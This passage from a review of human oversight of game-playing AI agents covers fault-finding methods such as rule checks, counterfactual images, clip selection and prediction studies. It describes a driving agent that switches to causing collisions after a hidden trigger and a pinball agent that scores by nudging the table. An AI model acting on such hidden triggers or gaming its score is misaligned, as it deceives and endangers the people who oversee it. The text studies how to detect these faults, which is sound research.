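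*T*(swap(*s*), swap(*a*), swap(*b*)) = swap(*T*(*s*, *a*, *b*))

should hold for every board and every pair of purchases. To test this, the program creates the swapped board, runs the agent's network on it and compares the two predictions. People looking at the ordinary tree could not do that, because the swapped board never appears in it.

The developers tried some of these rules on one lost game, in which the agent had made 103,520 forecasts of one board from another over 29 decisions:

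| Impossible forecast | Times found | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's top base gains health | 26,540 | Almost every decision after the first two |
| Opponent's bottom base loses health with no troops to attack it | 6,311 | First five decisions |
| Agent's top base gains health | 2,403 | Five decisions |
| Immortals without a building | 663 | Three decisions, 611 of them at the last |
| Banelings without a building | 2 | Second decision |

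About a quarter of forecasts broke the first rule, but that share may overstate the problem, because the rule counted any gain of more than 5 health points and a base has 2,000. The boards in one tree are also often near copies, so a single recurring error can produce thousands of violations. The counts are more useful for showing where errors occur. For example, the contrast between immortals and banelings fits the developers' guess that the agent had learned less about immortals because it rarely bought them.

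Seven graduate students who had taken a reinforcement learning course, but had never seen this agent, then wrote their own rules. In a two-hour session that began with a half-hour tutorial, they produced 126 rules. The researchers judged 98 of them correct and 12 reasonable grounds for suspicion, such as a rule that banelings should do damage when the opponent has bought no immortals. The other 16 rested on a misunderstanding of the game. About two thirds of the usable rules were not based on the examples the students had received.

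The students' approaches varied a lot. One wrote 41 usable rules, many of which applied the same idea to another lane or player, while another wrote 13 that covered ten kinds of error. The study counted rules but didn't measure what share of the agent's faults they exposed, so its results can't be compared with the reviewers' recall of 23%.

Unlike a person, a computer can apply rules to every forecast in a game without getting tired. Khanna's team had used scripts to collect the ten bugs, so their participants were searching by eye for errors that software could find. People are needed before a rule is written, to notice that a base has gained health and realise that this should never happen. A review could be a good way to get ideas for rules.

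But a rule finds only the kind of error that someone has thought of, and these rules test each forecast separately. Lam and colleagues assume that the agent combines its forecasts soundly, so that any mistake must come from the networks. That assumption is doubtful in Tug-of-War, because both players buy at the same time, but the agent plans as though the opponent could see its purchase and reply. In games like rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a capable opponent is often to be unpredictable, but this agent always picks the purchase with the highest value. Its strategy could therefore be poor even if its forecasts obeyed every rule.

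### What the procedure costs and requires

Khanna and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so they can attribute the improvement to the procedure as a whole, but not to any particular part of it. Reviewers using the procedure answered more questions about each decision, had to search row by row, explained every problem in more detail and could label it. Having to finish each row might have been enough to produce more reports, in which case simply telling reviewers to work through the display in order could provide much of the benefit. Both groups had to predict, so the prediction step doesn't explain the difference.

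The reviewers also spent significantly longer on both decisions. Some of their advantage may come from searching longer, although people who stop early because they don't know what else to look for might need a procedure to keep them searching. The reviewers did not report a significantly higher workload than the comparison group on a standard questionnaire, but 14 of the 65 participants did not fill it in.

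A thorough review is slow. Participants had to spend at least 10 minutes on each decision and could spend up to 40. At that rate, reviewing all 40 decisions of a full game would take about 7 to 27 hours, even though participants saw only a small part of each tree. That might be worthwhile before an agent goes into use or after a serious accident. For more routine reviews, someone would have to choose a few decisions, as the experts did, and could easily miss faults in the rest.

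Reviewers must also know the domain well enough to recognise an impossible forecast. Ten hours of strategy games and a long tutorial were enough for these simple rules. In a hospital or a power station, fewer of the errors would be forecasts of impossible events and more would be matters of professional judgement, so reviewers would need more expertise and would probably disagree more often. The participants also knew from the start that the agent would lose, which was a strong hint that it had faults to find.

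The method depends just as heavily on the agent. People can read the boards this agent plans with because its designers described each one by troop numbers, buildings and health. Some planning agents, such as DeepMind's MuZero, search through internal states that people can't read this way, and Lam's team say they can't apply their rules to those agents. An agent that doesn't plan has no tree to show. People could still go through the seven steps with it, but the students who saw only purchases and values in the 2021 study could argue mostly about strategy.

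All the evidence for the procedure comes from one research group and one game. XAITK's *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)*, a page in a collection of tools for explainable AI, describes the benefits as "believed to be domain-independent", but this is more a hope than a finding. Oregon State University reported that two of the lead researchers were looking for partners to test the method further, and named agriculture, energy and robotics as fields of interest.

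*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a more recent tool that applies the idea to teams of people and AI agents. The tool plays back a mission from both points of view, and a language model answers questions about what the agent was doing and why. This could spare people from having to read a search tree. However, the language model doesn't see the video, and it relies on a document about how the agent works to answer questions about the agent's decisions. If the agent's actual reasoning differs from that document, the answers may describe what the agent was supposed to do and hide the fault the reviewer is looking for.

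## Defects that do not stop the agent from winning

People reviewing the Tug-of-War agent could read its forecasts and knew from the start that it would lose. A supervisor may have neither advantage, because an agent can have a serious defect and still win. When 60 people watched two agents win at the arcade game Space Invaders, 36 identified the one with a defective sensor, only a little better than guessing. None of them could say what that agent was unable to see.

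### An agent that could not see its own ship

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) wanted to help people without machine learning expertise decide whether an agent is fit for use. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which the player moves a ship, shoots at approaching aliens and shelters under barriers. One agent saw the whole screen. For the other, the researchers masked the region containing the ship, so it never saw where its own ship was. After 160 million steps of training, the masked agent's average score was almost the same as the normal agent's.

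The participants played the game for five minutes, then watched one complete game by each agent, in random order. The researchers had chosen games in which the agent destroyed every alien and avoided every bullet. They told participants that one agent had a sensor malfunction, and asked which one it was and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

Thirty-six people correctly picked the flawed agent, 19 picked the normal one, and five said they couldn't tell. Olson's team slightly overstate the result when they say people could not identify the flaw just by watching. If the 55 people who chose an agent had been guessing at random, there was a less than 2% chance that 36 or more would be right. The videos may therefore have contained a faint clue, though about a third of those who chose still blamed the wrong agent.

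If the 36 people who picked the right agent had then guessed at random what it was blind to, about nine would have said the ship. None did, so something must have led them away from it. Presumably they doubted that an agent could dodge every bullet without seeing its own ship. The agent may have learned to infer the ship's position from other things on the screen, such as the shots the ship fired.

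### Changing the screen until the agent changes its move

Half of the participants then saw counterfactual images. Each shows roughly the smallest change to the screen that would make the agent act differently. For example, if the agent is moving left and shooting, the program looks for a very similar screen on which the agent would move right. If an alien has disappeared from the new screen, that alien probably influenced the agent's choice.

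The agent's neural network turns each screen into a list of 256 numbers, and then turns that list into a probability for each action. The researchers' program compresses the list to 128 numbers and searches for a new list, *z*, that makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖*z* − *z*₀‖² + log(1 − *π*(*z*, *a′*))

Here *z*₀ is the list for the actual screen, *a′* is the alternative action, and *π*(*z*, *a′*) is the probability that the agent would take that action. The first term penalises large changes. The second falls as the alternative action becomes more likely. With invented numbers, three candidates might compare like this:

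| Squared distance from the actual screen | Probability of the alternative action | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.3 − 0.69 = −0.39 |
| 1.0 | 90% | 1.0 − 2.30 = −1.30 |
| 3.0 | 95% | 3.0 − 3.00 = 0.00 |

The program would choose the second candidate. The first is closer to the actual screen but leaves the agent undecided, and the third changes a lot for little gain. Another network then draws a complete screen that combines the original scene with the new action probabilities.

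The defective agent cannot see its ship, so moving the ship on the screen cannot change the agent's actions. The ship stayed in the same place in all of this agent's counterfactual images. Someone who compared them with the normal agent's images could therefore work out that the defective agent could not see its ship.

The other 30 participants saw real screens instead. For each moment, a program searched 25 million recorded frames for those in which the agent acted differently, and picked the one whose representation in the agent's network was most similar to that of the original. Both groups went through 20 moments, ten for each agent, from the games they had already watched. For each moment, they saw the original screen, the alternative and a picture highlighting the differences, and ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. They then saw a tally of their ticks and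 answered the original questions again.

| | Right agent | Wrong agent | Couldn't tell | Named the defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images: before | 17 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Generated images: after | 27 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Recorded frames: before | 19 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Recorded frames: after | 14 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

The generated images helped a great deal, but the recorded frames did not. With the recorded frames, five people named the defect, hardly more than the three or four expected from blind guessing. Even among 25 million frames, the closest match could have many extra or missing aliens. In one example, the defective agent's ship had moved, which hid the clue that people needed.

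According to one passage of the paper, both kinds of image significantly helped people identify the defective agent. This is wrong for the recorded frames, where correct answers fell from 19 to 14. The *p*-value given there, 0.0009, matches a test for any change in the mix of the three answers. Most of that change came from people who couldn't tell, whose number rose from two to seven.

The success of the generated images is also limited as evidence. Participants knew that one of the two agents was defective, had a normal agent for comparison and chose the defect from a list of four. A supervisor with a single agent may not know that it has a defect. The researchers also used a different setting of the image generator for the defective agent so that its images would show clear changes, which may have made the two agents easier to tell apart.

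The images are not perfectly accurate either. In a separate test, 30 people rated the realism of generated screens at 4.0 on a six-point scale, compared with almost 5.0 for real ones. One generated image from another game, Seaquest, contained two submarines, although no training image did. People could mistake an error like this for a fact about the agent.

### When a defect affects the play

A defect shows in an agent's play only when it changes the agent's actions, as with the false forecasts in Tug-of-War. Olson and colleagues encountered this when they tried hiding other parts of the game from an agent. An agent that saw only half the screen played only in that half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game under the barriers. People could easily spot both defects. But hiding the barriers had no noticeable effect, because the agent learned where they were during training.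 Someone watching ordinary games would have almost no chance of discovering that this agent couldn't see the barriers. If the barriers were moved, the agent would presumably play as if they hadn't been, much as the cleaning robot in the lander section might drive into a vase that had been moved.

The amount of footage matters too. Suppose a defect changes the agent's action in a share *p* of all short clips. Someone who watches *n* clips chosen at random will see it at least once with probability

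1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each clip has a 2% chance of showing the odd action, the probability that an observer will see it at least once is about 45% for 30 clips and 87% for 100. If the observer recognises the action only half the time, the probability of noticing it falls to 26% and 63%. Similarly, a person checking a software agent's work may miss an error in work that looks correct because they never try the case that exposes it.

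Assuming that viewers see random clips is also generous, because if a defect usually makes the agent lose when it affects play, winning games will contain few examples of it. Olson's team deliberately chose clean wins so that participants could not identify the defective agent by its losses. A company that shows customers only its agent's best performances would also hide such a defect, even without meaning to.

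Viewers may not recognise odd behaviour as odd even when it is on the screen throughout. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used heat maps to study an agent that scored very well at an Atari pinball game. The maps showed that the agent ignored its paddles. It scored by nudging the table so that the ball kept passing over a valuable switch. The researchers thought this would be hard to see from the play alone, but they did not test any observers, and someone who watched the paddles closely might have noticed.

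Whether the pinball agent is defective depends on what its owner wants. If the aim is a high score in this program, the strategy is excellent. On a real pinball machine, which stops the game when a player shakes it too hard, the same strategy would probably fail. A viewer who judges the agent by its score has no reason to look further. Olson's team also cite research finding that saliency heat maps on their own can lead people to wrong conclusions about an agent's behaviour.

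### Choosing the highlights

Nobody can watch every game an agent plays, so researchers have written programs that select short clips. One of these, HIGHLIGHTS, looks for moments when the agent's choice matters most according to its own action values. It measures the importance of a situation as

*I*(*s*) = maxₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*)

In the invented example from the first section, an agent valued its four possible attacks at 120, 118, −40 and −300, which gives that moment an importance of 420. If the values had been 120, −50, −60 and −70, the importance would be only 190, and the program would prioritize showing the first moment.

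Like loss in value, this rule relies on the agent's own estimates. An agent that fails to recognise a danger may give all its actions similar values just before an accident. The importance would then be close to zero, and the program might leave out the moment a supervisor most needs to see.

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compared several other ways of choosing clips. They used the game Frogger, in which the player guides frogs across a busy road and then across a river on floating logs. They built three agents with different strengths and weaknesses. The first could see cars at a moderate distance and performed very well. The second could see cars from much too far away. The third, called "fear-water", had the same vision as the first but received a different reward when it died in the river.

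Seeing too far can be a defect in these agents. For each of the four directions, an agent receives only a label such as "car", "log" or "empty", so one that can see a long way may get the same label for a car that is about to hit it and for one that is still far off.

The researchers showed people online short videos of each agent and asked about its abilities. A program had chosen the clips for each video by one of these criteria:

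| Criterion | Moments shown |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Situations the agent encountered most often, or least often |
| Certainty | Situations in which it nearly always took the same action, or in which its actions varied |
| Value | Situations it rated at least as highly as anything that could follow, or no more highly |
| Sequence | A likely path from a low-rated situation to a high-rated one |

To measure certainty, the program looked at how evenly the agent had spread its choices:

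*ξ* = −Σₐ *p*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*) / ln *N*

where *p*(*a*) is the share of times it took action *a* in that situation, and *N* is the number of possible actions. With Frogger's four moves, *ξ* is 0 if the agent always makes the same move, 0.5 if it divides its choices equally between two, and 1 if it makes all four equally often. A high value may reveal a situation that the agent never properly learned to handle.

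Sequeira and Gervasio found that people could form the wrong expectations of an agent if they saw only its good moments or only its bad ones. Clips of frequent and infrequent situations gave a correct impression of the agent's general ability because they covered a wide range of its behavior. Short sequences in which the agent got out of difficulty and reached a goal gave an accurate picture of its strategy.

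One would expect this if a weakness shows only in certain situations. Clips of the river may reveal little about an agent that misjudges cars, as may clips of the road about one that treats water unusually. But all three agents played the same simple game, and people in this study judged how well agents performed different parts of a task, which is easier than finding the cause of a particular fault.

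The recordings a program selects its clips from also matter. Sequeira and Gervasio point out that recordings made during training can include difficulties the agent faced while learning, whereas those made after training better represent what it does now. A supervisor might want both, because mistakes from training could suggest situations to test. But showing those mistakes without saying when they happened would make the finished agent look worse than it is.

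### Letting observers choose the footage

Someone who suspects a particular fault may need clips that no general rule would select. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a tool for finding such clips. The user uses menus to describe how a clip should start and end, and can add a condition about what happens in between. For example, they can ask for clips in which a car starts in the top lane behind another car and finishes in the bottom lane. The program translates the request into a logical formula and searches a library of recordings for matches.

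The researchers tested the tool with an agent that drove a simulated car on a four-lane motorway. The agent had two policies and switched from one to the other when a trigger event occurred. In the main version, it drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, and then it started trying to collide with other cars. An observer who never saw the trigger event would see only normal driving.

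Thirteen graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning tried to find the trigger. Eight used the search tool. The other five received 40 clips in a fixed order, which a version of HIGHLIGHTS had selected for importance and variety. Each session lasted about 45 minutes and had three tasks:

1. Participants chose the trigger from four options, for an agent that started to favour the top lane once the trigger occurred.
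2. They watched two clips of the agent that tried to cause collisions, learned what its fault was, and suggested possible triggers.
3. They tested their ideas with the search tool or the fixed clips and gave a final answer.

All eight people with the search tool solved the first task. The people with fixed clips had to wait for one of the options to appear, and mostly chose the one they had seen most often. The table shows the results of the other two tasks:

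| | Search tool (8 people) | Fixed clips (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Included the exact trigger in their first ideas | 2 | 4 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched in the final task | 30 | 47 |

The group with fixed clips started with better ideas but finished with worse answers, even though they watched more footage. Three of them identified the correct trigger but then dropped it for a broader explanation that was only partly right. This mistake is easy to make without the right clips, because confirming that the fault requires both the second lane and a car below means seeing the agent in the second lane with no car below it, and also in another lane with a car below it. One participant complained that watching the same behaviour repeatedly was no use "because I need to refute".

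Participants also said that the program that chose the fixed clips tended to select moments close to a crash and did not always include the event that had set off the dangerous driving. A rule based on importance will favour a crash because it has large consequences, but the event that set off the dangerous driving may look like an ordinary moment on the road.

Four successes out of eight against one out of five is weak evidence for the clear advantage that Amitai and colleagues describe for their tool. If the tool made no difference, at least four of the five successes would still fall in the larger group by chance about 32% of the time. One group also started with better ideas, so it had more room to get worse. The paper's first author ran every session and may have unintentionally influenced participants.

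How the two groups worked is more convincing than their final scores. Six of the eight people with the search tool revised their first ideas, and four of those six improved their answers. One first blamed the car's speed, then identified the exact trigger after nine searches. Another correctly suspected the second lane and a car below, then searched for cases where the agent was above a car in another lane to check whether the lane mattered.

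A search tool helps only if users can think of something to search for and the menus include it. Three people in this group suggested causes that the tutorial and examples had not mentioned, such as speed. The tool also retrieves only what is in the library. One participant tried to set the agent a difficult manoeuvre to see whether it would fail, and the researcher had to explain that the system could only show manoeuvres the agent had completed. The generated images in the Space Invaders experiment can show things that the recordings do not, but they may contain errors that real footage would not.

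The tool doesn't seem to require much expertise. In a separate online test, 38 people without special training matched searches with clips and written descriptions. They answered four of the six questions correctly about 90% of the time. Their most common mistakes were confusing "behind" with "in front of" and misunderstanding the condition about the middle of a clip. However, the researchers did not ask them to find a fault.

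### How large a difference people can see

Some defects do cost an agent games. Dodge and colleagues studied how well people can tell such agents apart in the ranking experiment that supplied the design of the agent on the 36-square board. They started with one trained agent and made "mutants" of it. To make a mutant, they copied the agent's neural network, chose one of its six layers and added a random number to every weight in that layer:

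*w′* = *w* + *ε*, where *ε* ~ N(0, *σ*²)

The weights are the numbers that determine how the network turns a board into estimates. A larger *σ* usually does more damage, so researchers can produce agents of many strengths without training each one. Dodge's team made 24 mutants and kept five that were fairly evenly spread in ability. The original and these five then each played 1,000 games against each of the others.

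Ten people tried to rank the six agents from best to worst. They had up to two hours and could choose which agents played each other. They saw who won each game and could also consult the three displays of the agent's values, so their results do not show what people can learn from watching alone.

| True rank | Layer altered | *σ* | Wins in 5,000 games | People who ranked it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
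| 1 | None | – | 4,470 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 3,811 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 2,712 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 2,017 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1,474 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 503 | 7 |

Two people got the whole order right. Altogether, participants put 29 of 60 agents in the correct place, whereas random orders would average 10. Of the 31 agents they misplaced, 23 were one place off. So people could usually tell a strong agent from a weak one, but they often confused agents next to each other in the ranking, whose win rates differed by 11 to 22 percentage points.

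The third and fourth agents were the hardest to rank. Their overall records differed by almost 700 wins, but in games against each other, the third won only 526 of 1,000. Someone comparing them head to head would have needed a large number of games to see which was better.

Luck also misled people about agents that were further apart in skill. The best agent beat the second-best in 726 of 1,000 games. A person who judged them by one game would have ranked them in the wrong order 27% of the time, and a person who judged them by the best of three would have done so 18% of the time. One of the two people who ranked the agents perfectly watched 34 games, including one in which the worst agent beat the best.

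Four participants who watched many games quickly ranked 4.25 agents correctly on average, while five who studied fewer games more closely ranked only two correctly. Participants chose their own approach and the groups were tiny, so this is at most a hint that seeing more games helps. Keeping track of the games also matters. One participant who had recorded only the winners thought they had not yet seen the weakest agent, although it had played in three of the seven games they had watched.

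How strong an agent looks depends on its opponent. The fourth agent beat the fifth in 592 of 1,000 games, but the fifth did better against an opponent that moved at random, winning 81% of games to the fourth's 73%. An observer who had watched only the games against the random opponent would have wrongly ranked the fifth agent above the fourth. Different opponents lead to different positions, and each agent's damage presumably matters more in some positions than in others.

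Mutants are useful for measuring how well people notice a loss of skill, but they may not resemble the defects that matter most in practice. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that random noise may differ from the systematic errors typical of machine learning. Their mutants also weren't trained further after being damaged, so they could not learn to compensate. The Space Invaders agent trained with its defect from the beginning and learned to score almost as well as the normal one, so comparing their results would have revealed very little, however many games one watched.

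## Asking for a prediction before showing the move

Researchers mostly ask people to predict an agent's moves to measure how well they understand the agent. But predicting a move before seeing it might also change what people learn about the agent, or whether they notice its faults. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to either predict a game-playing agent's moves or just watch them, and then tested how many of its faults they found. In the closest experiment, people who practised predicting a simulated robot's routes later predicted them somewhat better than people who had only watched. That difference could be due to chance, and the robot had no faults to find.

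*Micro-entries* (2020), a paper on assessing mental models, notes that researchers usually ask people for predictions right after they have used a system, but could also ask for predictions and reasons throughout a session. That would show how understanding develops, but if answering the questions changes people's understanding, the results would no longer describe an ordinary user.

### How predicting could help

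Someone who commits to a prediction before seeing the move can hardly miss that it was wrong. If they expected the agent to defend its base and it attacks instead, they have a reason to ask why. Someone who is only watching may accept the attack without wondering whether it made sense.

Surprise is a useful warning only if the observer usually predicts well, though. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them faulty, and every faulty decision surprises the observer. The observer also mispredicts some of the sound ones:

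| Sound moves predicted correctly | Surprises at sound moves | Surprises at faulty moves | Share of surprises that are faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490 | 20 | 4% |
| 80% | 196 | 20 | 9% |
| 95% | 49 | 20 | 29% |

Participants in Four Towers and on the 36-square board made so many wrong predictions that most of their surprises would have come from not understanding the agent rather than from a fault in it.

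A written forecast may also protect against hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that one had expected it. Observers who feel they knew all along what the agent would do have no reason to revise their idea of it, but a written forecast lets them check what they actually expected.

Hindsight can also make sound decisions look foolish. Participants in the Tug-of-War experiment knew from the start that the agent would lose, so they may have judged some reasonable purchases too harshly. Asking them to predict each purchase could not prevent this, because they already knew the final result.

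### How it could get in the way

An observer who has learned an agent's bad habit will predict it correctly and feel no surprise. For instance, an observer who knew that the Four Towers agent ignored enemy tanks would expect it to leave a threatened ally undefended, and might stop asking whether it should. Surprise is therefore more likely to expose an occasional fault than a regular one. To catch regular faults too, researchers could ask observers both what the agent will do and what it should do. A difference between the two answers would point to a possible fault before the agent moved.

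Committing to an answer can also anchor people, pulling their later judgements towards their first guess. An observer who predicts an attack because they think the agent is aggressive may interpret its next few moves as aggressive too. And predicting takes time and effort that observers could spend examining the agent.

Asking about the next move also focuses people on that move, when the fault may lie in the longer plan. People can answer such questions well without knowing the system's objective. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski and colleagues (2026) compared 1,250 participants' accounts of an algorithm with its true objective. Participants whose accounts matched completely predicted correctly 97.5% of the time, but 8% of participants reached at least 80% accuracy with an account that matched poorly or not at all. An observer whose only task is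 to predict has little reason to give up a shortcut that works, even if it would fail in a new situation.

### What the agent experiments leave open

All participants had to make predictions in Four Towers, in the trial of the structured review and in the experiment by Hamid and colleagues, so none of these can show whether predicting helped. Khanna and colleagues, who ran the review trial, included the prediction questions to get participants "active in trying to figure out the AI's reasoning", so they used prediction partly as an intervention.

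Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also used prediction to get people thinking about the agent. They showed 30 people online an agent playing StarCraft II. Ten saw only its behaviour, and the other twenty also saw one of two kinds of explanation. Participants then watched new play, predicted the agent's next action, and explained its behaviour in their own words on the same page. Each did this eight times, producing 240 explanations in total. The researchers were interested in these explanations, not the predictions.

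Most of the explanations referred to a future action that the current one would make possible, such as training marines to attack later. Madumal's team took this as evidence of how people naturally explain an agent's behaviour, and designed an explanation system around it. But participants had just answered a question about the agent's next action, which may well have led them to mention future actions in their explanations. The experiment had no group that explained without predicting, so it can't show how large any such effect was.

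### Watching a robot or predicting its route

In the closest direct test, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, taught people online how a simulated agent weighs different penalties and rewards. In one of the two tasks, a robot delivers a package on a grid. The penalty for crossing a muddy square is three times the penalty for making a move, so the robot will take two extra moves to avoid the mud, but not four. Participants knew which features mattered and had to infer how much. The researchers disguised mud and other objects as coloured shapes so that people could not rely on what they already knew about them.

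Lee's team recruited 206 people and analysed the results of 204, with 68 in each of three groups. One group only watched demonstrations of the robot's routes. A second group also predicted the robot's route on a new map after each short lesson, and saw the correct route if they were wrong. The third group did the same, but after a mistake they also received an extra demonstration and further tests until they got one right. The median number of demonstrations and tests combined was the same in every group, so those who predicted did not have more material to learn from.

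Everyone then predicted routes on six new maps for each task. The score was regret, the reward the robot would lose by following the participant's route instead of its own. If the delivery robot would have made two extra moves to avoid a muddy square, a participant who sent it through the mud would incur a regret of 3 − 2 = 1, where 1 is the reward lost per move. Like loss in value on the 36-square board, regret gives partial credit for routes that are nearly as good as the robot's.

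Average regret, on the paper's own scale, was 0.42 for people who only watched, 0.29 for those who predicted and 0.24 for those who predicted and received extra teaching. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant (*p* = 0.027), and it came mainly from the harder task, in which the agent could pick up a skateboard to travel more efficiently. The extra teaching was aimed at people's mistakes, so the result is better evidence for responsive teaching than for predicting.

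The relevant comparison is between 0.42 and 0.29. The published test statistic implies that participants' averages had a standard deviation of about 0.4, so the gap is roughly a third of a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from just below zero to about 0.27, and correcting for the comparison of three groups would widen it. Predicting may therefore have reduced regret by more than half or not at all.

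Some of any benefit could also come from practice with the test, because only the people who predicted during the lessons had already answered the kind of question that later measured their learning. A fairer test would use a different task, such as spotting a route that the robot should not have taken. Lee and colleagues couldn't include that task because their robot always took the best route for its rewards.

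In the skateboard task, people who predicted without extra teaching rated the lessons' usability at 2.64 out of 5, compared with 3.21 for people who only watched (*p* = 0.006). The researchers suspect that people found it frustrating to discover a gap in their understanding and get no further help. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they said they understood the agent.

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) used the same two tasks to test additions to the prediction exercise. All 39 participants predicted the robot's route on new maps. One group also explained their answers. Another first saw a wrong route, based on a common mistake in an earlier study, and had to say what was wrong with it before correcting it. This is close to finding faults, but participants already knew the route was wrong, so they didn't have to notice that themselves.

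Neither addition significantly improved people's later predictions or significantly changed how taxing they found the learning. Narayan suggests that both may still help people remember a policy, because the two groups with additions improved between a test on the day and one 24 to 36 hours later, while the control group got worse. But only 30 people returned for the later test, and the groups' changes did not differ significantly. In pilot sessions, people tended to rate tests as more informative when the answers confirmed what they already believed, so they may not value the surprises that make predicting useful.

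### Feedback and activity

Prediction may teach people little if they never find out whether they were right. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), participants tried to predict the answers or failures of an AI that answered questions about images. All saw the same 100 images, but only some were told immediately after each training example whether their prediction was correct. When the task was to predict failures, those given this feedback were 13 percentage points more accurate. The sample was small, with two people in each condition for each of seven questions. Still, the result suggests that the benefit comes from learning the answer, and that predicting had little chance to improve anyone's understanding in the lander experiment, where nobody saw how a landing ended.

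Other kinds of activity might work as well as predicting. In *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, Qian and Unhelkar (2022) let people request particular demonstrations from an agent, without having to forecast anything. Their results suggest that such interactive teaching can help people build accurate mental models in less time than non-interactive methods. A trial that found predicting better than passive watching would therefore still need to separate the effect of forecasting from the effect of effort.

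### Physics demonstrations

Physics teachers have tested predicting against watching more directly. Crouch, Fagen and colleagues (2004), in *Classroom Demonstrations*, studied seven demonstrations in a university course with 133 students, such as rolling balls down two differently shaped tracks to see which arrived first. Each class section watched a demonstration, predicted its outcome before watching, predicted and then discussed it, or did not see it. The sections rotated through these conditions from week to week. At the end of the semester, 122 students answered questions about the same situations:

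| Condition | Answers | Correct outcome | Correct explanation | Class time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 297 | 61% | 22% | 0 min |
| Watched | 220 | 70% | 24% | 11 min |
| Predicted, then watched | 179 | 77% | 30% | 13 min |
| Predicted, watched and discussed | 158 | 82% | 32% | 21 min |

Students who predicted without discussion were right only 26% of the time in class, so the result could have surprised most of them. Crouch's team conclude that spending a couple of minutes predicting improves understanding, but their significance tests compare each condition only with no demonstration. Students who predicted did better than those who just watched, by 7 percentage points for outcomes and 6 for explanations. A simple test of those differences gives *p*-values of about 0.12 and 0.18, and even this test is too generous because it treats answers from the same student as independent.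 The results favour predicting but are far from conclusive.

*Effective In-Class Demonstrations*, a page by Northeastern's teaching centre, CATLR, says prediction has "a dramatic impact" on remembering and explaining demonstrations. It cites Crouch's team and a later study by Miller and colleagues, in which about 40% of students did not remember the correct outcome the next day. Conference slides by Crouch, Fagen and colleagues (2006) summarise psychological research as finding that people remember what they expect to see. So an observer who expects an agent to play well might remember a faulty move as a sound one. Comparing a written prediction with a recording of the move would guard against this, but a prediction that nobody checks might make the problem worse by strengthening the expectation.

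The slides also describe earlier research in which seeing a demonstration somewhat improved students' ability to predict its outcome but not their understanding of the concepts. In Four Towers, by contrast, people with both displays described the agent better but didn't predict it better. So a benefit for one ability can't be assumed to carry over to another, and certainly not to fault-finding, because an agent can do something it shouldn't, whereas a falling ball always obeys the laws of physics.

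### Deciding first and freezing the screen

Designers of decision aids use a related method called cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a computer's advice. For example, a doctor might have to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This is meant to stop people from adopting a wrong answer just because the computer gave it.

The doctor has to work out the right answer rather than predict the AI's, so cognitive forcing is closer to fault-finding than next-move prediction is. If the two diagnoses differ, at least one is wrong, and the doctor has a reason to look again. But if the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, their agreement may make both look more reliable than they are.

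*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) uses a similar sequence for training. People first answer a set of selected examples themselves, then find out how they and the AI did. About half of the trained participants correctly identified the kind of case the AI got wrong, and their performance improved. This is encouraging because it concerns an AI's errors rather than its ordinary behaviour. But the training combined answering first with feedback and selected examples, so the result does not show how much answering first helped by itself.

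The engineer Mica Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure how well pilots and other operators understand what is going on around them. Aviation researchers freeze a simulation at an unannounced moment, blank the displays, and ask the operator what is present, what it means and what will happen next. They score the answers against the simulation's record and then let the task continue.

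Researchers disagree about whether freezes alter the performance that researchers want to measure. Defenders argue that short interruptions do little harm, and that operators can't prepare for questions that come at random moments and cover many subjects. Critics object that a freeze breaks the operator's concentration and gives them time to reflect and a hint about what to watch for afterwards.

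Extra reflection and better-directed attention would be flaws in a measurement, but they are desirable when predict-first is used as an intervention. The dispute also shows that pausing and asking can have separate effects. If an experiment only compares paused play with uninterrupted play, any benefit could come from the question or from the extra time to look. Pilots who fly equally well with and without freezes might still notice different things, so finding no effect on performance would not rule out an effect on fault-finding.

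### How to isolate the effect

A decisive trial would randomly assign people to predict the agent's moves or only watch, and would give half of each group a faulty agent and half a sound one. The replay would pause at the same moments and for the same length of time for everyone, then show the agent's move, but only the prediction group would have to commit to an answer during the pause. Another group could describe the current position instead, to test whether any activity during the pause has the same effect as predicting.

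After each move, all participants would report whether anything was wrong and how sure they were. None of them would know in advance whether their agent was faulty. The researchers would score recall for the faulty agent and false alarms for the sound one.

The sound agent is essential for measuring false alarms. In the Tug-of-War trial, every participant's display contained all ten bugs, and Khanna's team did not ask anyone to certify that any part of it was error-free. Some reviewers did so anyway, and about 70 of their labels marked something as not a problem after all. But the study did not measure how often people correctly left sound reasoning alone. When an agent is faulty, researchers also can't always tell whether a complaint is a false alarm or a real fault they missed.

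Three invented results show why recall alone would not be enough:

| Group | Recall | False alarms | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | 40% | 10% | 1.0 |
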